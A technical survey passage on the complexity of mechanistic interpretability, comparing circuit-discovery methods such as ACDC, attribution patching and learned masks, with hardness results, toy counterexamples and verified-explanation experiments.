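A researcher may expect the smallest patch to contain only a few neurons. A problem with a parameter k, such as the size of the patch, is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · N^c, where c does not depend on k. For k = 10 and N = 10,000 neurons, a running time of 2^k · N is only about ten million steps.

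W[1]-hard problems are at least as hard as finding a clique of k vertices, and W[2]-hard problems are at least as hard as finding a dominating set of k vertices. W[2] contains W[1], so neither kind of problem is fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1].

Adolfi and colleagues prove that ablation is W[1]-hard on networks with three hidden layers, one input and one output, with the size of the ablated set as a parameter. Clamping is W[1]-hard with a single hidden layer. The proof for clamping uses a version of the Clique network in which every vertex neuron starts at 0, so changing the output with k neurons means clamping the vertices of a clique at 1. Clamping k edge neurons directly isn't enough when k is at least 4, because changing the output requires k(k − 1)/2 of them.

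Patching is W[2]-hard with three hidden layers, because the dominating set and the patch have the same size. The paper claims that this holds even when all biases are small, but the output neuron's bias in its network grows with the number of vertices. A simpler network repairs the claim. Replace each AND and NOT pair by one neuron,

ReLU(1 − sum of the copies of the vertex and its neighbours),

and let the network output 1 if none of these neurons fires. With x all zeros and y all ones, a patch again has to be a dominating set, no bias exceeds 1, and two hidden layers are enough. Necessary circuits are also hard with two hidden layers, since hitting set is W[2]-hard.

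Adolfi and colleagues cite Chen and Lin's theorem to rule out constant approximation ratios for ablation, clamping and patching. Older results on dominating set, which assume only P ≠ NP, would have been enough. The newer theorem also covers cases where the smallest dominating set is small. In the older proofs, its size grows as a power of the number of vertices. If it stayed much smaller, exhaustive search would solve NP-hard problems far faster than researchers think possible.

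Chen and Lin avoid this by starting from the clique problem with a small k. They show that no algorithm running in time f(k) · n^c achieves any constant ratio for dominating set unless FPT = W[1]. This rules out constant-ratio polynomial-time algorithms even when we know in advance that the minimum is at most, say, log log n. The networks preserve the size of the set, so knowing that a tiny patch of neurons exists gives no efficient general way to find one even ten times as large.

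Later work extends this to ratios that grow with k. *A Survey on Approximation in Parameterized Complexity* (2020) reports that it is W[1]-hard to tell a graph with a dominating set of size k from one where every dominating set has at least F(k) · k vertices, for any computable function F. So unless FPT = W[1], a fixed-parameter algorithm cannot guarantee even a patch of 2^k · k neurons when the smallest patch has k.

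### What the paper marks as open

The summary table in Adolfi and colleagues' paper marks these questions as open:

- how well one can approximate the smallest subset-minimal sufficient circuit, and how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size;
- whether quasi-minimal circuits and quasi-minimal patches are still easy to find when they must work on every input;
- how hard the global search is for "gnostic" neurons, which respond strongly to every input in one group and to none in another;
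- how well one can approximate a circuit's robustness, and whether global robustness is fixed-parameter tractable when the region tested is small.

The first question is partly answered because the smallest sufficient circuit is always subset-minimal. An algorithm that returned a nearly smallest subset-minimal circuit would therefore also approximate the smallest sufficient circuit, so the ratio of about 1.001 is ruled out here too. It is still unknown whether requiring subset-minimality rules out larger ratios.

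Robustness is the largest k such that removing any k neurons leaves the output unchanged. When the whole network is tested, it is one less than the size of the smallest ablation set. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes it within an additive error that grows more slowly than every power of the problem's size, unless P = NP. They leave multiplicative approximation open, but by the padding construction, estimating robustness within a factor of N^(1−ε) is also NP-hard, both locally and globally. In the ablation version of the ten-variable example, the robustness is at most 9 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 999 if it isn't.

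Testing local robustness for a small region of h neurons takes at most 2^h runs of the network, or about a million for 20 neurons. The paper's main text calls the global version tractable, but the proof also requires a small number of inputs. Without that condition, the global version is coNP-hard even for a region of one neuron. Suppose the network outputs φ(x) AND g, where φ is a formula and g is a neuron that is always 1. Removing g changes the output on some input exactly when φ is satisfiable.

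### Allowing a small error in the output

All these problems require an exact match or a change in a binary output. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying networks with continuous outputs, where a circuit or patch could count as successful if its output is close enough to the target. They note that continuous values make some problems easier but not others. For example, linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the variables must be 0 or 1. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is NP-hard whether the lines can run in any direction or only horizontally and vertically.

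A fixed tolerance would not make the worst case of patching easier. If we remove the final threshold from the 25-neuron network, its output is still exactly 0 or 1 for every patch. Any tolerance below 1 therefore allows the same patches as before, and for a larger tolerance we could increase the output weights to get the same result. Tolerance could help only where the output changes gradually as more neurons are patched, or where the error is averaged over many inputs. How much it helps in those cases is an open question.

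## What do patching and pruning methods guarantee about circuit size?

No commonly used method guarantees a circuit close to the smallest possible size. At best, these methods guarantee that removing any part of the circuit makes it fail, but such a circuit can still be many times larger than the minimum. They would lack a stronger guarantee even if P equalled NP, because they can return an oversized circuit even when the smallest one is easy to compute.

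### Patching one component at a time

In one example, a unit fires if its total input is at least 99. Component a contributes 99 and components b1, ..., b99 contribute 1 each, so the total is 198. The smallest sufficient circuit is {a}.

The simplest method removes each component in turn, by ablation or patching, and records how much the output changes. In this example, the total is 99 without a and 197 without one of the b's, so the unit still fires after every removal. Keeping only the components whose removal changes the output would therefore keep none of them.

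Researchers call this noising, because it puts corrupted activations into a normal run. Denoising starts from a run on a corrupted input, in which all contributions here are 0, and restores one component's normal activation. Restoring component a makes the unit fire and restoring any one of the b components does not, so denoising finds the smallest circuit immediately. But it misses components that only work together. Suppose a unit fires when its inputs total at least 2, and it has four inputs that contribute 1 each. Any two of them form a sufficient circuit, but removing one leaves 3 and restoring one gives only 1, so neither method shows an effect for any of them.

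Testing n components in this way takes n tests. The tests measure each component's effect separately, so they don't guarantee anything about the effect of removing several components together.

### Greedy removal

Greedy methods leave each removed component out while they test the next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the best-known one, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It treats the network as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another. The user supplies prompts that show the behaviour of interest, corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. ACDC then takes these steps:

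1. Start with the whole graph and go through the components from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full network's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

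ACDC is still in use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies it to language models of several sizes and selects a separate threshold for each.

On the threshold unit, the result of greedy removal depends on the order in which it tests components. If it tests a first, it removes a, because the unit still fires without it. The remaining components total exactly 99, so none of the b's can be removed, and the circuit has 99 components instead of one. Further passes don't help, because this circuit is subset-minimal. The minimum is easy to find by ranking the components by contribution and keeping the largest until they add up to 99, so the failure is due to the method rather than the hardness of the problem.

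A random removal order would nearly always work here, since greedy removal goes wrong only if it tries a first. With 1,000 b's instead of 99, a random order fails about 90% of the time, because greedy removal drops a whenever at least 99 b's are left. The probability that at least one of fifty random orders works is still above 99%. With a million b's, only about one order in 10,000 works.

By default, ACDC goes through layers from last to first, and through the attention heads in each layer from highest- to lowest-numbered. The head numbers are arbitrary labels, yet Conmy and colleagues got better results on a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence when they went through the heads in the opposite order.

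### What a pass guarantees

Hadad and colleagues analyse greedy removal with a fixed test, which judges whether a circuit is faithful regardless of the steps that led to it. They prove that a single pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit, but the circuit it returns may be a different one. Take again the network that outputs "yes" if p + q − r is at least 1, with all three neurons at 1. Removing p or q would lower the sum to 0, so the algorithm keeps both. Removing r raises the sum to 2, so the algorithm removes it. The resulting circuit {p, q} has no breaking point, because removing either neuron would still leave the output at "yes". The quasi-minimal circuit was {p, q, r}, which the algorithm started with.

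A second pass removes p and leaves {q}. Repeating passes until one removes nothing always produces a locally minimal circuit, because that last pass tested every remaining component and could not remove any.

If adding components never breaks faithfulness, one pass of removals is enough, and the result is even subset-minimal. A component that can't be removed from a circuit without breaking faithfulness then can't be removed from any smaller circuit within it either, so later removals never invalidate an earlier decision to keep a component.

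### Binary search for a breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues find a quasi-minimal circuit with far fewer tests. They number the components from 1 to n and remove the first m. The circuit that remains is the full network when m = 0, which is faithful, and empty when m = n, which we assume is unfaithful. So for some m, the remaining circuit is faithful but becomes unfaithful when the next component is removed.

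Binary search finds a breaking point by repeatedly testing the circuit at the midpoint of the range. If that circuit is faithful, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the range. Otherwise, it becomes the new upper end. The circuit at the lower end is therefore always faithful, and the one at the upper end never is. When the two ends are adjacent, their circuits differ by a single component, which is a breaking point.

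For the threshold unit in the order a, b1, ..., b99, the search tests m = 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 2. Only m = 1 leaves a faithful circuit, so the search returns all 99 b's, with b1 as the breaking point. If a comes last instead, the search tests m = 50, 75, 87, 93, 96, 98 and 99. Each test leaves a faithful circuit containing a, so the search returns {a}.

The argument works for any test of faithfulness, even if the circuits switch between faithful and unfaithful many times along the way, but the search finds only one breaking point. If component 1 is essential and the other 99 do nothing, every midpoint is unfaithful and the search returns all 100 components. Adolfi and colleagues note that weights and gradients can steer the search towards smaller circuits, for example by putting the components that seem least important first. The same kind of search also finds a quasi-minimal patch by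 starting with every component patched and undoing the patches in blocks.

The table compares the number of tests, using the roughly 32,000 edges of the small language model GPT-2 Small as an example.

| Method | Tests for n components | Tests for 32,000 edges | Guarantee with a fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log2 n | 15 | returns a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | n | 32,000 | visits a quasi-minimal circuit; returns a subset-minimal one if adding components never breaks faithfulness |
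| Repeated greedy passes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | at most about 512 million | returns a locally minimal circuit |

More tests don't always give a smaller circuit. In the XOR network with components v1 to v6, only v6 can be removed by itself, so greedy removal stops at {v1, ..., v5} in any order. Binary search in the order v2, v3, v6, v4, v5, v1 first removes v2, v3 and v6 together, which preserves the output. It then finds that v4 can't also be removed and returns {v1, v4, v5} after two tests. This circuit is smaller because binary search removed v2 and v3, which cancel each other, in one step. Other orders can give larger circuits. For their ReLU network with cancelling pairs, Hadad and colleagues give an order in which all three methods keep every unit.

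### A threshold for each step

These guarantees don't fully apply to ACDC, because its threshold τ limits how much the divergence may rise at each step, not its total size. After r removals, the divergence is below rτ. For 32,000 edges and τ = 0.01, that bound is 320, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Pruning by how much each removal lowers the output can delete the whole circuit. Suppose the threshold unit outputs total/99 up to a total of 99 and 1 above that, and the method removes a component whenever doing so lowers the output by less than τ = 0.02. If it tries a first, it removes a because the output doesn't change. Removing each b then lowers the output by only about 0.01, so the method removes every b too, leaving an empty circuit that outputs 0. If the method instead required the output to stay at or above 0.98, it would remove a and one b and then stop.

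*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the threshold τ as a balance between size and faithfulness, where a higher τ gives smaller circuits that deviate more from the full model. Greedy removal doesn't guarantee smaller circuits at a higher τ either. If the 99 b's are replaced with 49 that contribute 2 each, and a is tested first, removing a leaves a total of 98 and lowers the output by 0.01. With τ = 0.005, greedy removal keeps a and removes all the b's. With τ = 0.015, it removes a but keeps all 49 b's, because removing any one of them would now lower the output by 0.02. The higher threshold gives a circuit that is 49 times larger and slightly less faithful.

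The choice of measure also affects circuit size. In one task that Conmy and colleagues studied, the model completes a sentence in which Mary gives something to John. Researchers often measure success by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Some attention heads reduce this gap, so removing them improves the measured performance. ACDC therefore drops them, which makes the circuit smaller but less like the network. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds. In one run of an early version that maximised the logit difference, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as ACDC removed edges, compared with 3.55 for the circuit researchers had found by hand.

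The replacement values can also change the circuit's size. In a task about completing the documentation of a Python function, a threshold of 0.067 gave a circuit with 98 edges when the replacement values were corrupted activations and 177 when they were zeros.

### Gradient estimates

Testing 32,000 edges one by one is slow for large models. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects from one gradient. If F is the measure of performance and a component's activation changes from C(x) on the clean input to C(x′) on the corrupted one, the estimated effect is

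(C(x′) − C(x)) · ∂F/∂C,

with the gradient taken at the clean input. This needs one run on each input and one backward pass, however many components there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the method to edges later that year. A researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps the top k. The size of the circuit is therefore the researcher's choice, and only running the circuit shows whether it is faithful.

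When the threshold unit's total is 198, its output is flat at 1, so the gradient is zero and all 100 components score 0. Conmy and colleagues found the same problem in a toy transformer containing an OR gate, which is on if either of its two inputs is on. A pruning score nearly identical to attribution patching recovered neither input, while ACDC recovered one.

A newer version, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. This solves the problem for the threshold unit. As the total input rises from 0 to 198, the gradient is 1/99 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 1/198. Component a scores 99/198 = 0.5 and each b scores about 0.005, so a ranks first.

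But a ranking treats each component separately, so it can't tell when several components do the same job. Suppose the output is

10 · min(1, c1 + ... + c9) + d,

where all ten components have the value 1. One of the c's and d are enough for the full output of 11. With averaged gradients, each c scores 10/9 and d scores 1. The ranking therefore takes all nine c's before d and needs ten components instead of two.

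*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recover 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recover 79–99%. A fast ranking method like EAP-IG may therefore need a much larger circuit to be as faithful as ACDC.

### Learned masks and the sparsity penalty

Mask learning decides about all components together. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 it has its normal activation, at 0 the corrupted one, and in between a mixture. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to minimise

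divergence from the full network + λ · (sum of the mask values),

or a similar penalty on the number of components kept. At the end, rounding turns each mask into 0 or 1. Cao, Sanh and Rush used learned masks in Subnetwork Probing (2021), which Conmy and colleagues adapted to circuits. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which learns a mask for every edge.

This works well on the threshold unit with the gradual output. Let the divergence be the amount by which the output falls below 1, and let λ be 0.1. If all masks start at 1, the penalty lowers them together until they reach 0.5 and the total is 99. Any further decrease in the total would reduce the output, and a's mask affects the output 99 times as strongly as each b's mask does. Gradient descent therefore raises a's mask to 1 while the others fall to 0.

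If gradient descent always found the combination of zeros and ones with the lowest sum of divergence and penalty, the result would be a smallest circuit for its own level of divergence. Any smaller circuit with no more divergence would have a lower sum. With a small enough λ, it would even be the smallest fully faithful circuit, so finding this combination is NP-hard in general. Gradient descent offers no guarantee of finding it, even when the problem is easy. Consider the output

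min(1, ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1) + 0.1 · (b1 + ... + b10)),

where every component has the value 1. The smallest circuit is {a1, a2}. If all masks start at 0.4, the two a's add up to only 0.8, so the ReLU is off and their gradient is zero. With λ = 0.05, the penalty pushes their masks to 0, while the masks of the b's rise to 1 because each b is worth 0.1. The method returns ten components instead of two. Starting the masks at 1 would have led it to the pair.

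Rounding fractional masks can also keep too many neurons or too few. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons and three outputs, and each pair of neurons feeds one output, which is on if its total input is at least 1. Two neurons are enough to keep all outputs on. Setting all three masks to 0.5 also keeps them on, with a mask sum of only 1.5. Rounding these masks up keeps all three neurons, and rounding them down keeps none.

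Some circuits don't minimise the sum for any λ. Suppose the best circuits with ten, five and zero components have divergences of 0, 0.6 and 1. The five-component circuit has a lower sum than the ten-component one only if λ is above 0.12, and a lower sum than the empty one only if λ is below 0.08. Someone who would accept a divergence of 0.6 therefore can't get the five-component circuit by adjusting λ, even with a perfect optimiser.

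Another approach is to limit the circuit's size in advance. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formulates the common goal of circuit discovery as minimising the divergence while leaving out at least a given share of the edges. The researcher can choose any size limit, but has to try several to find out how small the circuit can be.

### Components that can replace each other

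In most of these examples, the difficulty comes from components that can substitute for one another. Chen and colleagues analyse this using AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. When they use noising, greedy removal and learned masks recover all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but only some of those of OR gates. Gradient estimates taken at the clean input recover none of the inputs of OR gates.

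Chen and colleagues regard the missing inputs as a defect because they leave the circuit incomplete. When the circuit is removed from the network, another input may take over and preserve the behaviour. But leaving these inputs out is correct if the goal is the smallest sufficient circuit. They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains all edges into the AND and ADDER gates and any one edge into each OR gate.

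"Any one" is right if we count only the edges into the gate. The threshold unit fires if a is present or if all 99 b's are, so it acts as an OR gate with a on one side and an AND of the b's on the other. Choosing a gives a circuit with one component, and choosing the b's gives one with 99.

To find complete circuits, Chen and colleagues run an existing method once with noising and once with denoising, then combine the results. For the threshold unit, denoising looks for a small set of components that keeps the unit silent if they stay corrupted while all others are restored, such as a and any one b. The combined circuit then has two components if noising found {a}, and all 100 if it found the b's. Its size therefore still depends on the order in which components were removed, and requiring completeness does little to change it.

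### Order, tolerance or hardness?

Greedy removal can leave a circuit far too large if it removes components in a bad order. If adding components never breaks faithfulness, some order always leads to a smallest circuit. It removes everything outside that circuit first, which keeps each intermediate circuit faithful because it still contains the smallest one, and then nothing more can be removed. For the threshold unit, removing the components with the smallest contributions first is such an order. For the vertex cover networks with many outputs, an efficient rule that always found such an order would solve vertex cover, so no such rule exists unless P = NP.

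The choice of faithfulness test, by contrast, changes the minimum circuit size itself. Suppose the unit outputs its total instead of firing at 99. Reproducing the output of 198 exactly takes all 100 components, but if the output may fall by half, component a alone is enough. Under the exact test, no algorithm could find a circuit with fewer than 100 components, so a search that returns all 100 has not failed.

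Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems of finding minimal circuits, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They say this explains why its circuits contain superfluous parts and vary so much between tasks and settings. For the threshold unit, however, an unsuitable order or tolerance can produce large and variable circuits even though the minimum is easy to compute, so such circuits are not by themselves evidence that the problem is hard.

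A researcher can rerun the method with other orders to check for a bad one, and change the tolerance to see its effect. If every run returns a large circuit, the smallest circuit may also be large, or the runs may have missed a much smaller one. Telling these cases apart requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, which none of these methods provides.

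## Which guarantees on size can still be had?

If we can prove a lower bound on the minimum size, we can bound the ratio between the size of any explanation or circuit and the minimum. For example, if an algorithm finds an explanation with 120 pixels and proves that none has fewer than 80, the explanation is at most 1.5 times the minimum size. The hardness theorems rule out only a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a small ratio in advance for every network and every input. An algorithm can still prove a small ratio for a particular network and input, as long as it sometimes takes very long or ends with a poor ratio on others. Other guarantees become possible if we consider only typical inputs, limit what the network can compute, or look for one set of features that works on average.

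### Lower bounds from contrastive sets

A contrastive set is a set of features that can change the prediction while all the others keep their values. Every robust explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, because otherwise changing features outside the explanation could change the prediction. The earlier three-feature network outputs "yes" if at least two of the conditions x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 hold. On the input (1, 1, 0), any two features form a contrastive set. No single feature belongs to all three pairs, so an explanation needs at least two features.

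Conversely, any set of features that hits every contrastive set is an explanation. If a set is not an explanation, some change to the other features alters the prediction, so those other features form a contrastive set that it misses. The smallest explanation is therefore the minimum hitting set of all contrastive sets. The minimum hitting set of a partial list gives a lower bound on the explanation's size, because hitting some of the contrastive sets never takes more features than hitting all of them.

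Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, run two searches in parallel. The first starts with all features in the explanation and releases them one at a time, beginning with those that a fast heuristic called LIME ranks as least important. After each release, it calls a verifier, a program that determines whether any input within stated limits produces a given output. If the prediction can change, the search puts the feature back.

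The second search looks for small contrastive sets. It tests each feature alone, and then each pair of the remaining features. A feature that can change the prediction on its own belongs to every explanation. An explanation also needs at least one feature from each contrastive pair, which is the vertex cover problem again. The lower bound on the size of an explanation is therefore the number of single features plus the size of the smallest vertex cover. If this bound is 5 and the first search has found an explanation with 7 features, that explanation is at most 7/5 of the minimum size.

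Both bounds are always valid, so a user can stop the searches at any time. The first search slows down as it releases more features, because the verifier has more inputs to consider. Testing single features is fast because everything else is fixed, but testing pairs can take much longer because an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 of them. Results from each search can also save work in the other. A feature that can change the prediction on its own needs no further test, and once the first search releases one feature of a contrastive pair, it has to keep the other feature.

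Bassan and Katz tested this on two small networks with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For each, they chose the 100 images with the least confident predictions and allowed an hour per image on one processor core. The average ratio was 1.61 for digits and 1.19 for clothing (their appendix gives 1.23). The search finished within the hour for 16% of the digit images and all of the clothing images. The clothing images took about 140 seconds on average.

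These ratios may be too optimistic. Bassan and Katz computed the vertex cover with the standard greedy algorithm, which can return a cover twice the minimum size. Its size must therefore be halved to give a valid lower bound, and they don't report whether they did this. If they didn't, the ratios proven by the experiments could be up to twice as large. The choice of images probably lowered the ratios too, since small changes easily alter a nearly tied prediction.

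Grouping the pixels into patches makes the search much faster. With patches, the search finished within the hour for every digit, in 115 seconds on average. The explanations were at most 1.49 times the size of the smallest explanation made of whole patches, but the proven ratio to the smallest explanation made of single pixels rose from 1.61 to 5.13.

Singles and pairs can also fail to give any useful lower bound on the minimum. Suppose a unit outputs "yes" if at least 90 of its 100 binary features are 1, and in the input being explained all 100 are 1. Any 90 features form a smallest explanation. But changing the prediction requires flipping at least 11 features, so there are no contrastive singles or pairs and the lower bound is 0. The first search would find a smallest explanation, but the second could not confirm that it is smallest.

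### Searching for the exact minimum

An older method, which Bassan and Katz attribute to Ignatiev and colleagues, finds contrastive sets only as needed. It computes a minimum hitting set of the contrastive sets found so far and uses the verifier to check whether this hitting set is an explanation. If it is, no explanation is smaller, because the size of the hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any explanation. If it isn't, the verifier returns an input with a different prediction, and the features that changed form a new contrastive set.

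On the three-feature network, the method might proceed as follows:

| Hitting set tested | Input that changes the prediction | New contrastive set |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0, 0) | {x1, x2} |
| {x1} | (1, 0, 1) | {x2, x3} |
| {x2} | (0, 1, 1) | {x1, x3} |
| {x1, x2} | none | none |

The method needs four calls to the verifier to prove that two features are the minimum. For the unit with 100 features, it would have to list all sets of 11 features, about 1.4 × 10^14, before ruling out an explanation with 89 features. That problem is trivial to solve by counting, so a long running time doesn't show that an instance is hard for every method.

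### Writing a circuit search for a solver

Finding the smallest local circuit is NP-complete, so we can hand the whole search to a general-purpose solver. For integer programming, let cj be 1 if the circuit keeps neuron j and 0 if it doesn't. Let zj be the neuron's weighted input plus its bias, aj its activation, and U a number at least as large as any possible zj or −zj. An extra variable tj, also 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active. The constraints for a ReLU neuron are

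0 ≤ aj ≤ U · tj,

tj ≤ cj,

zj − U(1 − cj) ≤ aj ≤ zj + U(1 − tj).

The constraints force aj to be 0 if cj is 0 and to equal ReLU(zj) if cj is 1. The solver then minimises the sum of the cj while preserving the network's output on the given input.

For the three-feature network on (1, 1, 0), all three hidden neurons have the value 1, so the program reduces to c1 + c2 + c3 ≥ 1 and the minimum is one neuron. To cover more inputs, we add a copy of the constraints for each. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) add c2 ≥ 1, c3 ≥ 1 and c1 ≥ 1 respectively, which makes all three neurons necessary. This works for a few hundred inputs, but requiring the circuit to be correct on every combination of 100 binary features would take 2^100 copies.

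A MaxSAT solver takes the same problem in logical form. It must satisfy every clause that describes the network and the required output. Each neuron also has a clause that is true when the circuit leaves that neuron out, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can.

Integer-programming solvers also produce lower bounds by temporarily allowing fractional masks. In the earlier network where each pair of the three hidden neurons feeds one output, masks of 0.5 rounded badly, but their sum of 1.5 is the smallest that satisfies the constraints. A circuit has a whole number of neurons, so it needs at least two, which proves that a circuit with two neurons is a smallest one. If the solver runs out of time, it can still report the best circuit and the best lower bound it has found.

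### Circuits that stay faithful across a region

Hadad and colleagues pair a circuit with the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance anywhere in a region around the given images. Greedy removal uses this check to test faithfulness, instead of comparing the outputs on the images alone.

They tried this on four networks, one each for digits, small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to work for three images and for every input within a small distance of them, with removed components set to zero. The components were neurons for the digit network and convolutional filters for the others.

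| Network | Components | Average size, tested on images only | Share of these that stay faithful in the region | Average size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

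(The count of 34 for the digit network includes its ten output neurons. One table in the paper gives 31.)

The search without verification took less than half a second per circuit. The verified circuits are only 2% to 26% larger, so verification mainly adds time. But this depends on the size of the region. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of the digits change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the verified circuits grew to 28.8 neurons, most of the network, and none of the circuits tested on images alone stayed faithful.

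In a second experiment, the removed components could take any activations that occur together on some input in the region. The verifier runs a second copy of the network on that input and transfers its activations to the circuit. On the digits, this gave verified circuits with 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 when the search set removed neurons to zero and 19.2 when it used their averages. The verified circuits were probably smaller because activations from a nearby input disturb the network less than zeros do. 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 56% of those found with averages passed the new test. The photographs took longer, at 90 minutes per circuit, and the verified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters.

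### When is a verified circuit minimal?

Verification makes the circuits reliable across a region but doesn't by itself make them small. As with any test of faithfulness, a single greedy pass is certain to return a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for a test that varies both the input and the replacement values, under two conditions:

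- the region that supplies the replacement values contains the region of inputs;
- any values that different components take on different inputs in this region also occur together on a single input.

A component added to the circuit then takes a value that was already one of its possible replacements, so the larger circuit can't produce a new output.

The second condition is very strong. It fails for the earlier ReLU network with a single cancelling pair, x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because the two cancelling units always have the same value on any one input. A circuit that keeps only the first unit is faithful, since the other two take their values from another input x′ and cancel. Adding the second unit gives x + x − x′, which is wrong.

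The condition almost never holds in networks with several layers. The first layer's activations determine those of every later layer, so a later neuron's values can be combined freely with the first layer's activations only if that neuron is constant across the region. All four trained networks have several layers of components, so the theorem doesn't show that greedy removal finds subset-minimal circuits in them.

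A stricter test would restore the guarantee. It assigns each component an interval containing every value the component could produce when its inputs from the previous layer take any values in their own intervals. Each removed component can then take any value in its interval, independently of the others. A component added to the circuit still stays inside its interval, so adding it can't break faithfulness. But this test can make the smallest circuit much larger. In the example with cancelling units, the circuit would have to keep all three units.

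### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use the same duality as for explanations. A blocking set is a set of components that every faithful circuit intersects. If adding components never breaks faithfulness, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full network breaks faithfulness, and the smallest circuit is the minimum hitting set of all blocking sets.

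For each of 50 digits, they looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons and computed the minimum hitting set with the MaxSAT solver RC2. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 sets of that size to test, but the tests don't depend on one another, so 14 processes could run them in parallel. The hitting set was never larger than the circuit from greedy removal, and in some runs the two were the same size. Some hitting sets also passed the faithfulness test, which would make them circuits of the smallest possible size.

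These results also depend on the assumption that adding components never breaks faithfulness. Without it, the method can wrongly indicate that a circuit is as small as possible, as it does for the XOR network with components v1 to v6. Removing any one of v1, ..., v5 from the full network breaks faithfulness, so the method treats each of them as a blocking set. The hitting set is then {v1, ..., v5}, which is faithful and the same size as the circuit from greedy removal, even though v1 alone is faithful. Agreement in size between the hitting set and the greedy circuit is therefore no evidence that the assumption holds.

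Where the assumption does hold, the method doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because it isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Both the verifier and the hitting-set solver can take exponential time.

### Short certificates for most inputs

The hardness proofs rely on unusual inputs. In the padding example, the network outputs "yes" if a ten-variable formula φ is true or all 1,000 padding features are 1, and the proof uses the all-ones input. On a random input, some padding feature is almost certainly 0. Fixing that feature and the ten variables determines the output, so 11 features are enough to explain it whether or not φ is satisfiable.

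In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021), Guy Blanc, Jane Lange and Li-Yang Tan give an efficient algorithm that finds certificates for typical inputs. A certificate is a set of features that fixes the prediction. If a decision tree computes the same function as the network, the features tested along an input's path form a certificate. The full tree may be far too large to build, but the algorithm needs only one path. At each step it adds the feature that makes the prediction most stable under random changes to the input. The path stays short when the function has small certificates, because of a theorem by Smyth that relates certificate size to decision tree depth.

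According to a follow-up paper, *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022), these certificates are approximate and the guarantee is for the uniform distribution. So the algorithm, unlike those covered by the hardness theorems for robust explanations, may fail on some inputs and return certificates that allow a few errors.

### Monotone functions

A function is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a "yes" into a "no". The padding proof doesn't apply to such functions because it needs formulas with negated variables.

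The sensitivity of a function is the largest number of features, on any single input, that can each change the prediction alone. Its certificate complexity is the size of the smallest certificate for the input that needs the most features. For monotone functions, the two numbers are equal. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses an algorithm that finds, with high probability, a certificate whose size is at most a fixed power of the sensitivity. The number of times it runs the function is at most a fixed power of the sensitivity multiplied by the logarithm of the number of features. If the sensitivity stays the same, going from a thousand features to a million therefore only doubles this bound.

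This guarantee compares the certificate's size with the size needed on the worst input, not the given one, so it is not an approximation ratio. For example, the earlier function x1 OR (x2 AND ... AND xn) is monotone, and a certificate for the input (0, 1, ..., 1) needs n − 1 features. On the all-ones input, x1 is enough, but an algorithm could return the other n − 1 features and still meet the guarantee. Finding the smallest certificate for a given input also remains NP-hard for monotone functions, because the earlier one-hidden-layer network for vertex cover becomes monotone if we swap its two answers.

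### One set of features for all inputs

A global explanation is a single set of features that has to work across inputs. In the strict version, which Simas studied, these features determine the prediction on every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that when all combinations of feature values are allowed, the smallest such set is also the only subset-minimal one, because the features that two sufficient sets share are also sufficient. Deleting features one at a time, in any order, therefore reaches the exact minimum. A verifier still has to check each deletion, so this guarantee, too, comes without polynomial running time.

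Strict explanations often need nearly all the features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* studies a version that allows errors. For a set of features S, the score v(S) is the probability that the network makes the same prediction on a random input x and a second input z drawn with the same values on S. S is a global explanation if v(S) reaches a chosen threshold.

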